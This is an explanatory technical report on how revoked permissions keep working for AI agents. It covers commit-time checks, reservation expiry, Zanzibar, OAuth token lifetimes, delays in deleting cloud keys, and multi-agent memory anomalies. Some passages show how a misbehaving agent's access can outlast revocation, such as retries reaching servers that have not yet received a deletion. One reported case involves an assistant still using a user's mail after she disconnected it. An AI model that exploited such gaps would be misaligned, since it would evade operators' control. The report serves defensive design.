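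An agent can invalidate its own approval. In another LangChain test, all five models sent two changes to the same ticket in one message, both approved for version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the approval no longer covered the second. LangChain made both changes, while its protected version refused the second. Whether the refusal is useful depends on why the person approved the changes. It prevents a mistake if the first change makes the second harmful, but only adds an extra request if the changes are independent.

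Compared with a simpler program that performed the same checks, CommitGate added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the median time for the early check and less than one millisecond on average to the whole operation. The added delay would be larger for a service that currently checks nothing, because the whole operation took 47 to 57 milliseconds. Even 57 milliseconds is short compared with the seconds a model takes to prepare a request.

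### Reservations that outlive a revocation

An airline can check its own records while it issues a ticket, but it can't lock a customer's approval database at the same time.

Santos-Grueiro's solution is a *reservation*. Just before the action, the approval service issues a permit that names the exact effect, the version of the record and an expiry time. The airline can check this permit, although it can't check the approval itself. It accepts the permit only once, in the same step as the booking.

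But if a manager withdraws the approval one second after the approval service issues a 10-second reservation, the booking can still go through for almost nine more seconds. The reservation provides bounded staleness, like OpenAI's 35-second stop.

Clock errors extend the limit slightly. Let the reservation last τ seconds, and let each clock be wrong by at most ε. In the worst case, the approval service's clock is fast by ε when it issues the reservation at true time 0, so it sets the expiry time to ε + τ. If the airline's clock is slow by ε, it doesn't show that time until

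τ + 2ε

has passed. On the two cloud machines in the tests, the clocks differed by less than a millisecond, so the lifetime mattered far more than the clock error.

A shorter reservation lifetime leaves less time for a withdrawn approval to do harm, but more reservations expire unused. In one test, 16 workers shared a single client program and took a median of 342 milliseconds to use a reservation, so almost all of their requests failed when the lifetime was 100 milliseconds. When each worker had its own program, the delay fell to about 21 milliseconds and around 96 percent of requests succeeded. With a lifetime of 300 milliseconds, more than 99 percent succeeded. An agent should therefore request the reservation after the model has finished preparing the action, because otherwise the lifetime would have to cover the seconds or minutes of generation.

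A longer lifetime didn't help when 16 workers tried to change the same record. One succeeded, and its change made the version numbers in the other 15 reservations out of date.

Immediate revocation would require the approval service to be able to cancel reservations, or the two services to commit together. The rival design CONTINUITY rechecks for revocation at the last moment, so it refuses a permit that its owner has withdrawn. In Santos-Grueiro's comparison, however, it accepted a permit for version 7 of a ticket that had reached version 8. The reservation design refuses that request but can honor a withdrawn approval until the permit expires. The approval service may also learn of a revocation late, and that delay adds to τ + 2ε.

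### Missing facts and other routes

A commit-time check enforces only the conditions in its policy. OpenClaw's first repair of the script flaw failed because it compared the contents of only some kinds of script. BSC-R's designer, who built another rival system, reported 44.5 percent invalid commits for a reimplementation of Santos-Grueiro's method on a set of attacks designed for CONTINUITY. Santos-Grueiro answers that the reimplementation used a different policy and a different service, and that the attacks included additional kinds of violation. If so, the result reveals little about the original program, but it shows how much protection depends on what the policy covers.

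The check also needs access to the current facts. Medda and Gong (2026), in *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care*, describe a system in which ordinary code, rather than a model, decides whether an agent may contact a patient's relatives. They tested it on 18 scripted situations, without patients or a live model. The complete system refused to contact a relative after consent was withdrawn. When they kept the decision code but removed the stored record of current consent, the contact went ahead.

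A policy with too many conditions blocks harmless work. Santos-Grueiro tested nine permitted requests during which something irrelevant changed, such as another effect's approval. The check allowed all nine when each claim covered only the facts that mattered to its own effect, but refused all nine when the claims relied on one version counter for the whole service. Zheng and colleagues found the same weakness in guards that react to every new version number. To write a good policy, someone must therefore decide, for each kind of action, which changes would have altered the approver's decision.

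Like Khan's SoundGate, a commit-time check cannot stop an action that bypasses it. If a coding agent has its own password for the production server, it can act without going through the check, so the developer has to remove the password.

Sending a request can also reveal information before the service decides whether to carry it out. If an agent sends a patient's name to an outside booking service, the service can refuse the booking, but it has already received the name. Preventing this disclosure requires a check before the request leaves the agent's system.

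## How long a revoked permission keeps working in access-control systems

Commit-time authorization works only if the service that stores an approval returns its current status. Large companies keep permissions on many machines, and the nearest one may not have received a revocation yet. Many services accept a *token*, a signed digital pass, until it expires, without checking whether the permission still holds. An agent can therefore pass a permission check before every action even after someone has revoked its access.

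### The new enemy problem

*Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that stores permissions for hundreds of Google services, including Calendar, Drive, Photos and YouTube. Each permission is a short statement linking a user to an object, such as "Bob is a viewer of this folder". The statements about one object form its *access control list*. A list can refer to groups or other lists, so a single check may require many lookups.

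The new enemy problem arises when someone who has lost access can see material that others added afterward. In one example from Pang and colleagues, Alice removes Bob from a folder and then asks Charlie to move new documents into it, where they inherit the folder's permissions. If a permission check ignores the order of these two changes, it can apply the folder's old access list, which still includes Bob, to the new documents, and Bob can open them.

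In the other example, Alice removes Bob from a document and then asks Charlie to add text to it. If the server checks Bob's request against a permission list from before his removal, Bob can read the new text. Only one permission has changed, so this failure doesn't come from applying permission changes in the wrong order.

Alice may have asked Charlie by phone. The software then has no message from which to learn that the removal came first.

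### Timestamps and zookies

Zanzibar keeps its lists in Spanner, a Google database that runs across many data centers and uses synchronized clocks to give every write a timestamp. Spanner tracks how wrong each clock might be and waits out that uncertainty before it completes a write. If change *x* led to change *y*, even through a phone call, then

*T*(*x*) < *T*(*y*)

Each check uses a *snapshot*, the state of all the lists at one timestamp. In the folder example, suppose Alice removes Bob at 10:00:05 and Charlie links the new documents to the folder at 10:00:20. Any snapshot gives a safe answer. A snapshot from 10:00:00 still lists Bob as a viewer of the folder, but the new documents aren't linked to it yet. One from 10:00:25 includes both the link and Bob's removal.

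Snapshots alone don't solve the document example, because the text is stored outside Zanzibar. A check that uses the 10:00:00 snapshot finds Bob on the list, and the document service then shows him text from 10:00:20. To prevent this, Zanzibar uses a token called a *zookie*:

1. When Charlie is about to save the new text, the document service asks Zanzibar whether he may edit. Zanzibar answers from the latest data and returns a zookie, which contains a timestamp later than all earlier permission changes.
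2. The document service stores the zookie with the text in one indivisible write.
3. When Bob tries to open the document, the service sends the zookie with its question, and Zanzibar has to use a snapshot at least that recent.

The condition for a safe answer is therefore

*T*(snapshot) ≥ *T*(zookie) > *T*(removal)

The zookie hides its timestamp in an unreadable string, to discourage developers from choosing times of their own.

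### What Zanzibar gives up for speed

Zanzibar can answer most checks from a nearby copy of its data because a zookie sets only a minimum for how recent the data must be. Pang and colleagues rejected using the latest global data for every check because it would require slow messages between distant data centers and make the service less available. If a request has no zookie, the server uses the most recent snapshot it can read without slowing the answer.

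This protects new content, but it doesn't make every revocation immediate. Suppose an agent can read a contract that someone last edited yesterday, and the owner removes the agent's access at 10:00:00. The contract's zookie dates from yesterday, so it doesn't require a snapshot that includes the removal. A request at 10:00:03 may still succeed. The delay probably lasts seconds, since Google set the signals that keep the copies current to go out every eight seconds.

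If an agent can still read a contract for a few seconds after its permission is revoked, the delay may do little harm, because the agent could have copied the contract a minute earlier. The delay matters more if the agent is about to use its old permission to do something new, such as sign the contract.

The owner's change also produces a zookie, and any later check that includes it must reflect the removal. But the service the agent is using won't have that zookie unless someone passes it on. Edit requests are safer because Zanzibar always answers them from the latest data. But the service can save the edit in a separate step after the check, and a removal made between the two won't stop the edit.

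When Pang and colleagues described Zanzibar, it stored more than two trillion permission statements, with a full copy in more than 30 locations, and handled over 10 million requests a second on more than 10,000 servers. In a sample week in December 2018, checks with a zookie more than 10 seconds old outnumbered those with a newer one by about 100 to 1. Checks with the older zookies rarely needed data from another region. At the busiest times, half of them took no more than about 3 milliseconds and 99 percent took no more than 20.

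Checks that need fresher data are slower and more exposed to faults. Google counted such a check as successful if it finished within 15 seconds, because Spanner may need 10 seconds to replace a failed lead server. An agent's developer has to decide what the agent should do during that time, and before making a payment the agent should wait for the result.

### Why a signed token outlives its revocation

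An agent that calls an outside service usually identifies itself with an *access token*. Under OAuth 2.0, a common standard, a person authorizes the agent and an *authorization server* issues the token. Many tokens contain a list of permissions, an expiry time and a digital signature. The receiving service can check the signature and expiry time without contacting the authorization server, which is quick and keeps the service working if that server is down.

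A revocation changes a record at the authorization server but doesn't change the token. The token's signature is still correct, so a service that checks only the signature will accept it. According to Microsoft, a Microsoft 365 user could by default keep access for up to an hour after an administrator revoked it. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* page for Azure DevOps, a set of tools for software teams, gives the same limit for a deleted account. After the hour, the user's program has to request a new token, and the authorization server can refuse.

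OAuth also has a standard for revoking tokens early, RFC 7009. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) contrasts this method with *introspection*, in which the receiving service checks with the authorization server whether a token is still valid. Under RFC 7009, the client program that holds the token sends a revocation request to the authorization server, but the request doesn't reach the email or payment service that accepts the token. That service can detect the revocation at the next call if it uses introspection, but if it checks only signatures, it will accept the token until it expires.

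The request also has to come from the client. This works for an agent giving up its access after finishing its work, but not for a manager who wants to take access away from a misbehaving agent.

### Continuous access evaluation

Introspection adds a query to every call. Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, instead sends a notice when something changes, a method called *continuous access evaluation*. According to Insinuator, Microsoft released a public preview in October 2020 and made the feature generally available in January 2022.

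Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* page for Entra ID explains that Entra ID notifies services such as Exchange Online, SharePoint Online and Teams of critical events, such as when an administrator disables an account or someone changes its password. The services then refuse the account's tokens before they expire. They can also refuse a token when a user connects from a network that the company's rules don't allow. In August 2025, Microsoft announced that Azure DevOps also supported continuous access evaluation (Wong, 2025).

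Microsoft describes continuous access evaluation as "near real time", which allows for some delay. Petri's *Understanding and Exploring Continuous Access Evaluation for Azure Active Directory*, written during the preview, when Entra ID was still called Azure Active Directory, reported Microsoft's warning that some events could take up to 15 minutes to arrive. Graslie's *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous* also gives a target of minutes for critical events.

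Tokens also last longer under this system. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) quotes Microsoft's documentation, which gives a lifetime of up to 28 hours instead of the usual 60 to 90 minutes. Microsoft reasons that critical events and policy checks now end access, so applications can run longer without interruption or loss of security. Graslie agrees that the longer token is safer in practice, because a service can reject it at any time. Programs that don't support the system keep the one-hour token and can lose access only when they renew it.

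That argument holds only if the change triggers a notice and the notice arrives. Disabling an account triggers one, but withdrawing approval for a single payment isn't among the events Microsoft lists, so the payment service still has to check that approval itself.

Agents often run under their own identity, which Microsoft calls a *service principal*, instead of a person's account. This lets an administrator cut off an agent without locking out the person who uses it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) discusses an August 2026 Microsoft post about using continuous access evaluation to revoke a service principal's tokens instantly.

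### Delays at AWS and Google Cloud

Cloud providers also need time to spread a permission change across their own machines. According to AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM*, Amazon's identity service is eventually consistent, and caching can add to the delay. The document gives no maximum delay. AWS tells customers to confirm that a change has spread before relying on it, and to avoid making such changes in the parts of an application that must always work.

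Agavriloae's *IAM Persistence through Eventual Consistency* puts the delay before a revocation takes effect at about four seconds, and Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence* describes it as a few seconds.

Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* gives longer delays, about two minutes for a typical policy change and several minutes, possibly hours, for a change in group membership. Removing someone from a group generally takes longer to spread than adding them. The reverse would be safer, since a delayed removal is usually more dangerous than a delayed addition.

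Google Cloud's identity system runs on Zanzibar, according to Pang and colleagues. A product can therefore be slow to revoke access even if the permission store it is built on responds in milliseconds and keeps changes in order.

Researchers at Aikido Security measured a related delay with Google *API keys*, long-lived codes that programs use in place of a password. Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes* describes ten trials over two days. In each, the researchers created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests per second until no request had succeeded for several minutes. The keys kept working for a median of about 16 minutes after deletion, and for up to 23 minutes.

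Ten trials can't establish the maximum delay. If every trial is equally likely to be the longest, an eleventh has a 1 in 11 chance of lasting longer than the first ten. The delay may also change as Google updates its systems.

Hackread's *Deleted Google API Keys Remain Active up to 23 Minutes, Study Finds* reports that Google's management page immediately showed each key as deleted. An operator who deletes a misbehaving agent's key could therefore believe that the agent has lost access while the key still works. TechNadu's *Google API Keys Remain Usable After Deletion for up to 23 Minutes* reports that some servers rejected the deleted keys within seconds while others accepted them for nearly 23 minutes, so a single rejected request wouldn't confirm that access has ended.

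This uneven spread is a particular problem with agents because many automatically retry failed calls. A call refused by a server that has received the deletion may succeed on retry if it reaches one that hasn't. In the terms used earlier, the system lacks monotonic reads. A developer can reduce the risk by making the agent stop after a permission refusal and retry only after faults such as a lost connection.

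### A token revoked after five minutes

Suppose an agent receives a token with a 60-minute life and makes a call every 30 seconds, at 15 and 45 seconds past each minute. Its owner revokes the token exactly five minutes after it was issued. If the token continues to work for a time *D* after the revocation and the calls are *p* apart, the number of exposed calls is about

*D* / *p*

The table applies this to several designs. The delays in the middle rows are examples. Fifteen minutes is the longest delay reported for Microsoft's events, and two minutes is Google Cloud's typical delay for a policy change.

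| How the service learns of the revocation | Token works until | Exposed calls |
|---|---|---|
| Only by the token's expiry | 60 min | 110 |
| From an event that takes 15 minutes | 20 min | 30 |
| From an event that takes 1 minute | 6 min | 2 |
| From a check at each action, using a copy 2 minutes behind | 7 min | 4 |
| From a check at each action, using the current record | 5 min | 0 |

A revocation event that arrives quickly can stop an agent sooner than a check before each action, if the check reads a copy of the permissions that updates slowly. With a delay of four seconds, like the one Agavriloae reports for AWS, this agent would make no exposed calls, because its next call comes 15 seconds after the revocation. If the revocation were equally likely at any moment in the 30 seconds between calls, the chance of one exposed call would be 4/30, or about 13 percent.

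The last row assumes that the service checks the record and acts in one indivisible step.

Longer tokens change the comparison. If the token lasts 28 hours and the revocation event never arrives, the agent can continue for another 27 hours and 55 minutes, which is 3,350 calls. Let *q* be the share of events that fail to arrive, and let the others take 15 minutes. The average number of exposed calls is then

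30(1 − *q*) + 3,350*q*

This equals the 60-minute token's 110 calls when *q* is about 2.4 percent. If fewer events fail, the long token with events is better on average. But its worst case is about 30 times as bad, so an operator with a dangerous agent may prefer to combine events with a short token.

The number of calls is only a rough measure of harm, since a single call can be enough to copy thousands of emails.

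### Data copied before the disconnection

Revoking access stops an agent from fetching more data, but it doesn't remove what the agent has already stored. A user may find it hard to tell whether the agent is still fetching data or using what it stored earlier.

In August 2026, Claire Vo, the founder of an AI product, disconnected the personal assistant Instinct from her Google account. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* (2026) describes her report that the assistant summarized emails for her three hours later. The Google connection was off, but Instinct had kept copies of her mail for later searches. The newest stored email was from before the disconnection, and *Incident 1675* describes the case as the use of retained data, not as confirmed access to her Gmail account.

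The date of the newest email an assistant can report helps show whether it still has access after being disconnected. If that email arrived after the disconnection, the assistant still has access or is getting the mail another way. If it arrived earlier, a stored copy is enough to explain the answer, although the assistant might still have access that it hasn't used.

Instinct's *Privacy Policy*, revised five days after the incident, treats revoking access to Google and deleting the data as separate steps. Users can revoke access by asking the assistant or changing a setting. They can have the data deleted by requesting it or by deleting their account. Creator Economy's comparison of personal agents, *Instinct vs Grok Bot vs ChatGPT vs Hermes*, quotes the company's policy as stating that disconnecting a service doesn't automatically delete the data collected from it.

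Instinct complied if disconnecting meant only "read no more of my mail", but it missed an update if disconnecting meant "stop using my mail", because the instruction was never applied to the stored copy. A disconnect button could ask users which they mean, or apply the stricter meaning by default.

The same comparison describes Grok Bot, which runs a team of agents on a shared cloud computer. According to its documentation, deleting an agent leaves files and browser sessions behind, so both data and access may remain. A browser session may still be logged in to a website, which might let another agent on that computer act there. The user has to delete the files and end the sessions separately.

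Some designs avoid the problem by storing less data. Mistral AI's *How can I control or delete data connected to third-party tools?* explains that some of its assistant's connectors, such as those for email and calendars, fetch data only when a user asks for it. Once the user disconnects one, later requests fail, and there is no stored index to delete. However, every search depends on the outside service and may be slower than searching a local copy. Mistral also offers connectors that index content.

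An assistant that keeps an index of mail needs to receive notice of revocations as well as new messages. Similarly, services that keep their own copies of Zanzibar's permission data can subscribe to an ordered stream of every change. After a mail account is disconnected, an assistant could block searches of the affected mail at once and delete the copies afterward. Deletion from a large index can take time, and without the block the assistant could continue to quote the mail until deletion finished.

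## Agents that share a memory store

A team of agents often works from one shared store, such as a set of notes, a task list or a list of available tools. If there is only one copy, no agent has to wait for a revocation to reach it. But other agents can still change the store while one is generating.

In March 2026, Yu and colleagues pointed out the lack of formal definitions and compared such stores with the memory that a computer's processors share. They argued that agents need rules on when and in what order they see each other's writes, and a way to reconcile conflicting or outdated records. In June, Khan's study, the source of the trip-date example, defined several failures precisely enough for software to detect them.

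### Five anomalies

Khan treats the store as a set of named *cells*, such as "trip date". Let *r*(*i*) be the time when operation *i* reads its cells, and *w*(*i*) the time when it commits its writes.

*Stale generation* happens when another agent changes a cell between this agent's read and its commit. For operations *i* and *j* by different agents, and a cell *c* that *i* reads and *j* writes, the condition is

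*r*(*i*) < *w*(*j*) < *w*(*i*) and read(*i*, *c*) ≠ written(*j*, *c*)

In the trip-date example, *c* is the date, *i* is the flight booking and *j* is the change to 21 June. In a safety-relevant example, a prescribing agent might read "no known allergies" and order amoxicillin just after an intake agent has added a penicillin allergy.

A *phantom tool* is one that somebody removes after the agent has chosen it but before the agent uses it. If *p* is the chosen tool and tools(*t*) is the list of tools available at time *t*, then

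*p* ∈ tools(*r*(*i*)) and *p* ∉ tools(*w*(*i*))

For example, an administrator removes the flight-booking tool while the agent is drafting its request. This anomaly most closely resembles a revoked capability, as when an operator takes away an agent's file-deletion tool after an accident. The late call is harmless if the tool no longer works, but removing a tool from a list doesn't necessarily disable the service behind it.

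In a *causal cascade*, work survives after someone has retracted its basis. If operation *j* relied on operation *k*, directly or through others, then

*k* is aborted and *j* is not

If the user's agent moves the trip to 21 June, a hotel agent books that night, and the user's agent then retracts the change, the hotel booking remains. Similarly, a scanning agent could mark a file as safe and withdraw the result after another agent has shared the file. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a related "stale correction", in which an agent starts on a plan before receiving another agent's correction.

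*Tool-effect reordering* happens when an agent issues two or more effects in one order and they take effect in another:

committed(*i*) ≠ issued(*i*), although both contain the same effects

An agent might correct a trip date and then email the itinerary, but the email goes out with the old date because it is sent before the correction takes effect. In a safety failure that resembles the new enemy problem, an agent removes a contractor's access and then uploads a confidential file, but the upload finishes while the contractor still has access.

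In a *split view*, two agents read the same cell from different copies of the store and get different values. For example, the flight agent may see 21 June while the hotel agent sees 14 June, or one agent may see "withdrawn" while another sees "approved". Khan's main model has only one store, so a separate proof covers this case. It shows that two reads of the same version from a single main copy always agree, whereas a read from a lagging copy can differ. *Token Coherence* (2026) adapts a method from computer hardware in which a message marks an agent's copy as invalid once the original changes, but the agent can still use the old copy until that message arrives.

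### Levels L0 to L4

Khan arranges four of the anomalies in a ladder. Each level keeps the protections of the previous one and adds another.

| Level | Newly excluded | How | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Agents read and write freely | Live agent sessions |
| L1 | Stale generation | Locks, or a check of the agent's reads at commit | Proofs and live agent sessions |
| L2 | Causal cascade | Record what each result relied on, and undo dependent work | Proofs, and recorded live sessions replayed through the software |
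| L3 | Tool-effect reordering | Release effects in the order the agent issued them | Proofs, artificial schedules, and a LangGraph test with simulated tools |
| L4 | Phantom tool | Check the tool at commit, or fix the list of tools at the start | Proofs and artificial schedules |

Khan defined the four anomalies in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems, and a checking program found an example of each. Verus, a tool for proving properties of Rust programs, then confirmed that the detectors for stale generation, phantom tools and reordering report exactly the cases that fit the definitions. The cascade detector also flags some harmless cases, because ordinary logs don't record which results an operation relied on. The proofs assume that Rust's standard lock works correctly.

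Under the artificial schedules for L2, L3 and L4, the unguarded versions failed in all 1,000 runs of each test, and the guarded versions never failed. Because Khan designed the schedules to cause the failures, these results confirm that the programs match the proofs but don't show how often live agents would fail.

The four anomalies can be added to the ladder in any of 24 orders. Khan put phantom tools last because keeping the list of tools stable throughout an operation is the most demanding requirement. A builder worried about revoked capabilities can add the protection against phantom tools without the other three, since it works on separate data.

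The two mechanisms listed for L4 also have opposite effects on a revocation. A check at commit stops the operation if the tool is gone. Fixing the list of tools at the start prevents the mismatch between the plan and the call that the definition excludes, but work in progress continues to use the tool as it was then, even after the operator removes it. The executable version that Khan verified fixes the list at the start, so an L4 label alone doesn't guarantee that a revocation will take effect in time.

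A snapshot alone doesn't reach L1, because its condition covers only the time of the read:

read(*i*, *c*) = the latest value of *c* before *r*(*i*)

The trip booking meets this condition. L1 therefore also requires that no other agent has replaced the values with different ones before the commit.

Khan's definitions meet only part of the need that Yu and colleagues described. Software can use them to detect when an agent acts on a replaced value, but they don't specify how an agent should reconcile conflicting records. If one agent has noted "the client approved this" and another "the client has withdrawn", a third can read both current notes and choose the wrong one without any of Khan's anomalies occurring. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, credits Khan with the first formal consistency hierarchy for such systems, but lists revocation and control over how information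 spreads among what shared-memory designs leave implicit.

### How often stale generation happened

Khan ran 100 sessions of each of three workloads with GPT-4o, then repeated them with and without safeguards. The table shows the share of sessions with at least one stale generation.

| Workload | Unguarded, first run | Unguarded, repeated | With locks | With a check at commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
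| A planner writes a plan, then an executor reads it | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A reporter, a triager and an engineer handle a ticket | 35% | 33% | 0% | 3% |
| An editor and a reviewer work on one document | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The two extreme results follow from the design, because the planner and executor took strict turns, while the editor and reviewer both had to read the document before either wrote to it. Only the ticket workload's result depended on the models' behavior, and its 35 percent rate is compatible with a true rate of 26 to 44 percent.

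The remaining 3 percent came from triagers that read the first version of a ticket and handed over to the engineer without writing to the store. The software checked an operation's reads only if the operation also wrote to the store. Kung and Robinson's rule of validating queries before answering them would have covered these cases, and Khan recommends a stricter setting that does the same. A responder that only talks to the user needs this setting because it may never write to the store.

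Khan also ran 600 sessions based on public examples for two agent frameworks. Stale generation occurred in 90 of the 100 sessions in which a planner, an executor and a monitor shared a workspace. It never occurred in the other 500, where agents had no shared records to change.

Yang and colleagues argue that many failures blamed on poor coordination are really concurrency failures, but tests on existing logs don't support this. They cite MAST, a collection of agent logs in which 36.9 percent of failures involved misalignment between agents, and give stale reads and inconsistent state as the root cause. Khan ran the detector on 600 of those logs and found no stale generation, though few of them contained the kind of shared state that makes it possible. Khan's software couldn't convert another 642 logs, and the detector doesn't cover other concurrency failures, so the argument could still hold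 elsewhere.

### Does a changed input change the decision?

The main objection to counting stale generations is that an agent might have made the same decision with the new value. To measure this, Khan gave models the same prompt twice, changing only the value they had read, and checked whether the decision changed.

| Role | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Triager setting a ticket's priority, in a controlled test | 150 of 200 (75%) |
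| Reviewer assessing a document | 43 of 43 (100%) |
| Engineer resolving a ticket | 18 of 33 (55%) |
| Editor writing a definition | 0 of 100 (0%) |

A stale generation matters when the agent uses the outdated value. In the editor-reviewer workload, the reviewer had to assess the document, while the editor wrote its text without relying on the existing text. By this measure, 43 of the 143 stale generations mattered, or about 30 percent.

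The last three rows come from sessions in which the agent had read an empty cell before another agent filled it, so they measure the effect of missing information. Only the controlled test compared an old value with a newer one, and in that test the decision usually changed when the two values fell on opposite sides of a boundary between priorities. A language model judged the free-text decisions, and a person who checked 60 of them agreed with it on 59.

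Khan suggests estimating this rate for each role and intervening only above a threshold. For safety, the estimate should come from tests with warnings and revocations rather than ordinary edits. An editor that can safely ignore a colleague's draft may still need to see a note that a witness's name must not appear. The threshold should also depend on the possible harm, since a 1 percent chance of changing a medicine order may matter more than a 50 percent chance of changing a headline.

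In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) report a separate measurement with newer models. They gave an agent 40 questions about a set of files, changed facts that affected the answers, and restored the correct text as soon as the agent had read the wrong version, which stayed in its context. The number of wrong answers out of 40 was as follows.

| Model | No help | Alert that the file had changed | Old text updated or removed |
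|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 14 | 0 |
| GLM 5.2 | 25 | 17 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16 | 9 | 0 |

All three models answered every question correctly when nothing changed. The researchers chose facts that mattered, so the first column shows how often models failed to recover from an important outdated fact, not how often such facts occur. An alert alone helped only somewhat, because the model still had to reread the file. The best method recorded which file each piece of text came from. When the file changed, the method either corrected the text or removed it and made the agent read the file again. In this test it detected only edits made through one tool, so changes made another way would need their own detector.

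### Plans that a supervisor retracted

To test L2, Khan had a planner write a plan for a support ticket, an executor act on it, and a supervisor decide whether to retract it. Khan ran 200 sessions with each of three models. Claude Haiku 4.5 never retracted a plan, GPT-4o-mini retracted 15.5 percent, and Llama 3.2 retracted 44.5 percent, for a total of 120 retractions.

Khan replayed every session with and without the guard. In the 120 sessions with a retracted plan, the executor's result always survived without the guard and never survived with it. The guard records that the executor read the plan and undoes the executor's result whenever the plan is retracted, so this outcome follows from the design. The test mainly confirms that the software ran correctly on real agents' output.

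The guard discarded the executor's work in 20 percent of all sessions, and in 44.5 percent of those with Llama. Undoing a result reverses only changes to the store, so a system that relies on L2 has to hold back emails and other outside effects until the supervisor decides.

### Lost updates in deer-flow and Letta

A safety-relevant update can also disappear from the store before any other agent reads it. Users of deer-flow, ByteDance's open-source agent application, reported that a to-do list was visible while the agents worked but vanished when they finished. A later step had sent an empty value for the list. LangGraph, the library deer-flow is built on, by default keeps only the last value written, so the empty value replaced the list without raising an error.

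Khan reproduced the fault with code from the project. Two to-do items vanished under the default rule for merging updates but remained under deer-flow's own rule. However, the repair conflicted with a LangChain component that defined the same list differently, and removing the repair brought back the original fault. All components that write to a record therefore have to agree on how to merge changes.

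The missing list harmed nobody, but it could have included "don't contact the client before the lawyers approve". This failure is a lost update rather than a stale generation, and it shows what can happen at L0. Khan also proved that a list that adds every new entry to the end can't lose any. Such a list also keeps withdrawn instructions, so agents need a separate entry recording each withdrawal.

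Letta, a system that lets agents share blocks of text, lost updates much more often under load. In each of six rounds, Khan asked four agents at once to add a step to a shared plan, and 18 of the 24 additions disappeared. Letta's documentation warns of this problem and advises giving each agent its own section. Keeping warnings in a separate section that working agents can read but not overwrite would follow the same advice.

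### Tools that finished out of order in LangGraph

When a model's message contains several tool calls, LangGraph's standard component for running tools starts them all at once. Each call takes effect when it finishes, so a fast call can finish before a slow one that should have come first.

Khan tested this with five steps for launching a database: create it, update its structure, add data, build a search index and open it to users. The component and the models' requests were real, but the tools were simulations with different delays. GPT-4o-mini put several calls in one message in all 30 trials, and they took effect in the wrong order in 22. Llama 3.2 did so in three of 30 trials, with two reorderings. Claude Haiku 4.5 always made one call at a time and had no reorderings. In some runs, the software opened the database to users before creating it.

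LangGraph sorts the results back into the order of the requests, so the conversation log looked correct in all 33 trials with several calls, although the calls had run in the wrong order in 24 of them. An investigator would need timestamps from the tools themselves to detect this. Running the calls one after another removed every reordering, but it meant waiting for each tool in turn. Builders could save time by running only dependent calls in sequence, but someone would then have to identify the dependencies.

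### The cost of prevention

Locks added little or nothing to the cost of two of Khan's three workloads. The increases mentioned earlier came from the ticket workload, where the average model fee per session rose from 0.32 to 0.52 US cents with GPT-4o and from 1.24 to 2.77 cents with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Checking at commit added less overhead. It increased token use by 8 percent, but only on the planner-executor workload, in a comparison of 30 sessions. The software forced restarts at random in those sessions, at a rate of 5 percent, so the figure doesn't measure the overhead of real conflicts.

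A further experiment varied the amount of conflict among up to 16 agents using GPT-4o-mini. If *a* is the share of attempts that fail the check and restart, the extra token use was about

108% × *a*

Each restart adds roughly one generation. The increase is about 11 percent with one restart in ten attempts and about 97 percent with nine in ten.

In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found both methods unattractive when conflicts are frequent. They built ten pairs of tasks that were bound to interfere. In one pair, a repair agent replaces a faulty version of some services while another agent sets up a trial copy of one of them. The repair agent lists the services to fix, but just before it repairs them, the other agent copies the faulty version. The copy isn't on the list, so the repair agent doesn't fix it. Both agents report success, and the faulty copy is ready to receive real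 users.

| Method | Speed compared with one agent at a time | Tokens compared with one agent at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Locks | 1.04 times | not stated |
| Check at commit, then restart | 0.93 times | 1.83 times |
| CoAgent: notify the agent and let it repair its work | 1.4 times | 1.15 times |

Agents without coordination produced a correct result in only 13 percent of trials. Locks led to 0.81 deadlocks per trial, because agents read widely at the start and then blocked each other's writes. CoAgent instead tells an agent which fact has changed, and the agent redoes only the affected steps. In the example, the second agent corrected the version in its trial copy and kept the rest.

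The information in a refusal also affects what a blocked agent does next. Zheng and colleagues gave four small open models 1,839 refusals in cases where no retry was safe. When the refusal included only a notice that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the record, the models retried 48.2 percent of the time. With the current record, the rate fell to 26.6 percent. When the refusal also included the failed condition and its current value, the rate was 1.6 percent.

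CoAgent depends more on the model's judgment because it doesn't block most writes. In five of 100 trials, the notified agent misjudged whether the change affected its task. That failure rate may be acceptable for a configuration file that the agent can repair later, but it is high for a revoked payment. CoAgent does, however, hold payments and outgoing email until every agent earlier in its chosen order has finished. A revocation from a person outside the team has no place in that order, so CoAgent doesn't wait for one.

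## Plans and stored records that outlive the facts behind them

When one agent makes a plan and another carries it out, checking that their shared memory is up to date may not be enough. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) describes a planner that stores a plan to ship an order. The customer then cancels, which changes the stored requirement but leaves the plan in place. A second agent, the executor, fetches the newest requirement and the newest plan, follows the plan and ships the canceled order.

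This differs from stale generation because the planner had finished before the cancellation. The executor read the latest version of everything, but the plan was based on a requirement that no longer applied.

Chen and colleagues first looked for this failure in 30 model-run workflows with no checks. Only three executors held an old copy of the requirement, but 28 of the plans were based on it. In 25 workflows, the executor had the new requirement but an old plan; it followed the plan and took the wrong action in 15 of these, and acted correctly in the other 10. The researchers chose this measure after looking at the runs, so the counts are evidence that the failure happens but not a reliable estimate of how often.

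### Observation currency and derivation currency

Chen and colleagues give each stored item, such as a requirement, a series of numbered versions. Only one agent or service, the item's *owner*, may change it. For each item *x* that an action depends on, three versions matter:

- *F*(*x*), the version the planner used;
- *C*(*x*), the version the executor holds;
- *H*(*x*), the owner's current version.

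An action is *observation-current* if *C*(*x*) = *H*(*x*) for every such item, and *derivation-current* if *F*(*x*) = *H*(*x*) for every such item. An action can have either property without the other. Suppose the requirement has moved from version 3 to version 4.

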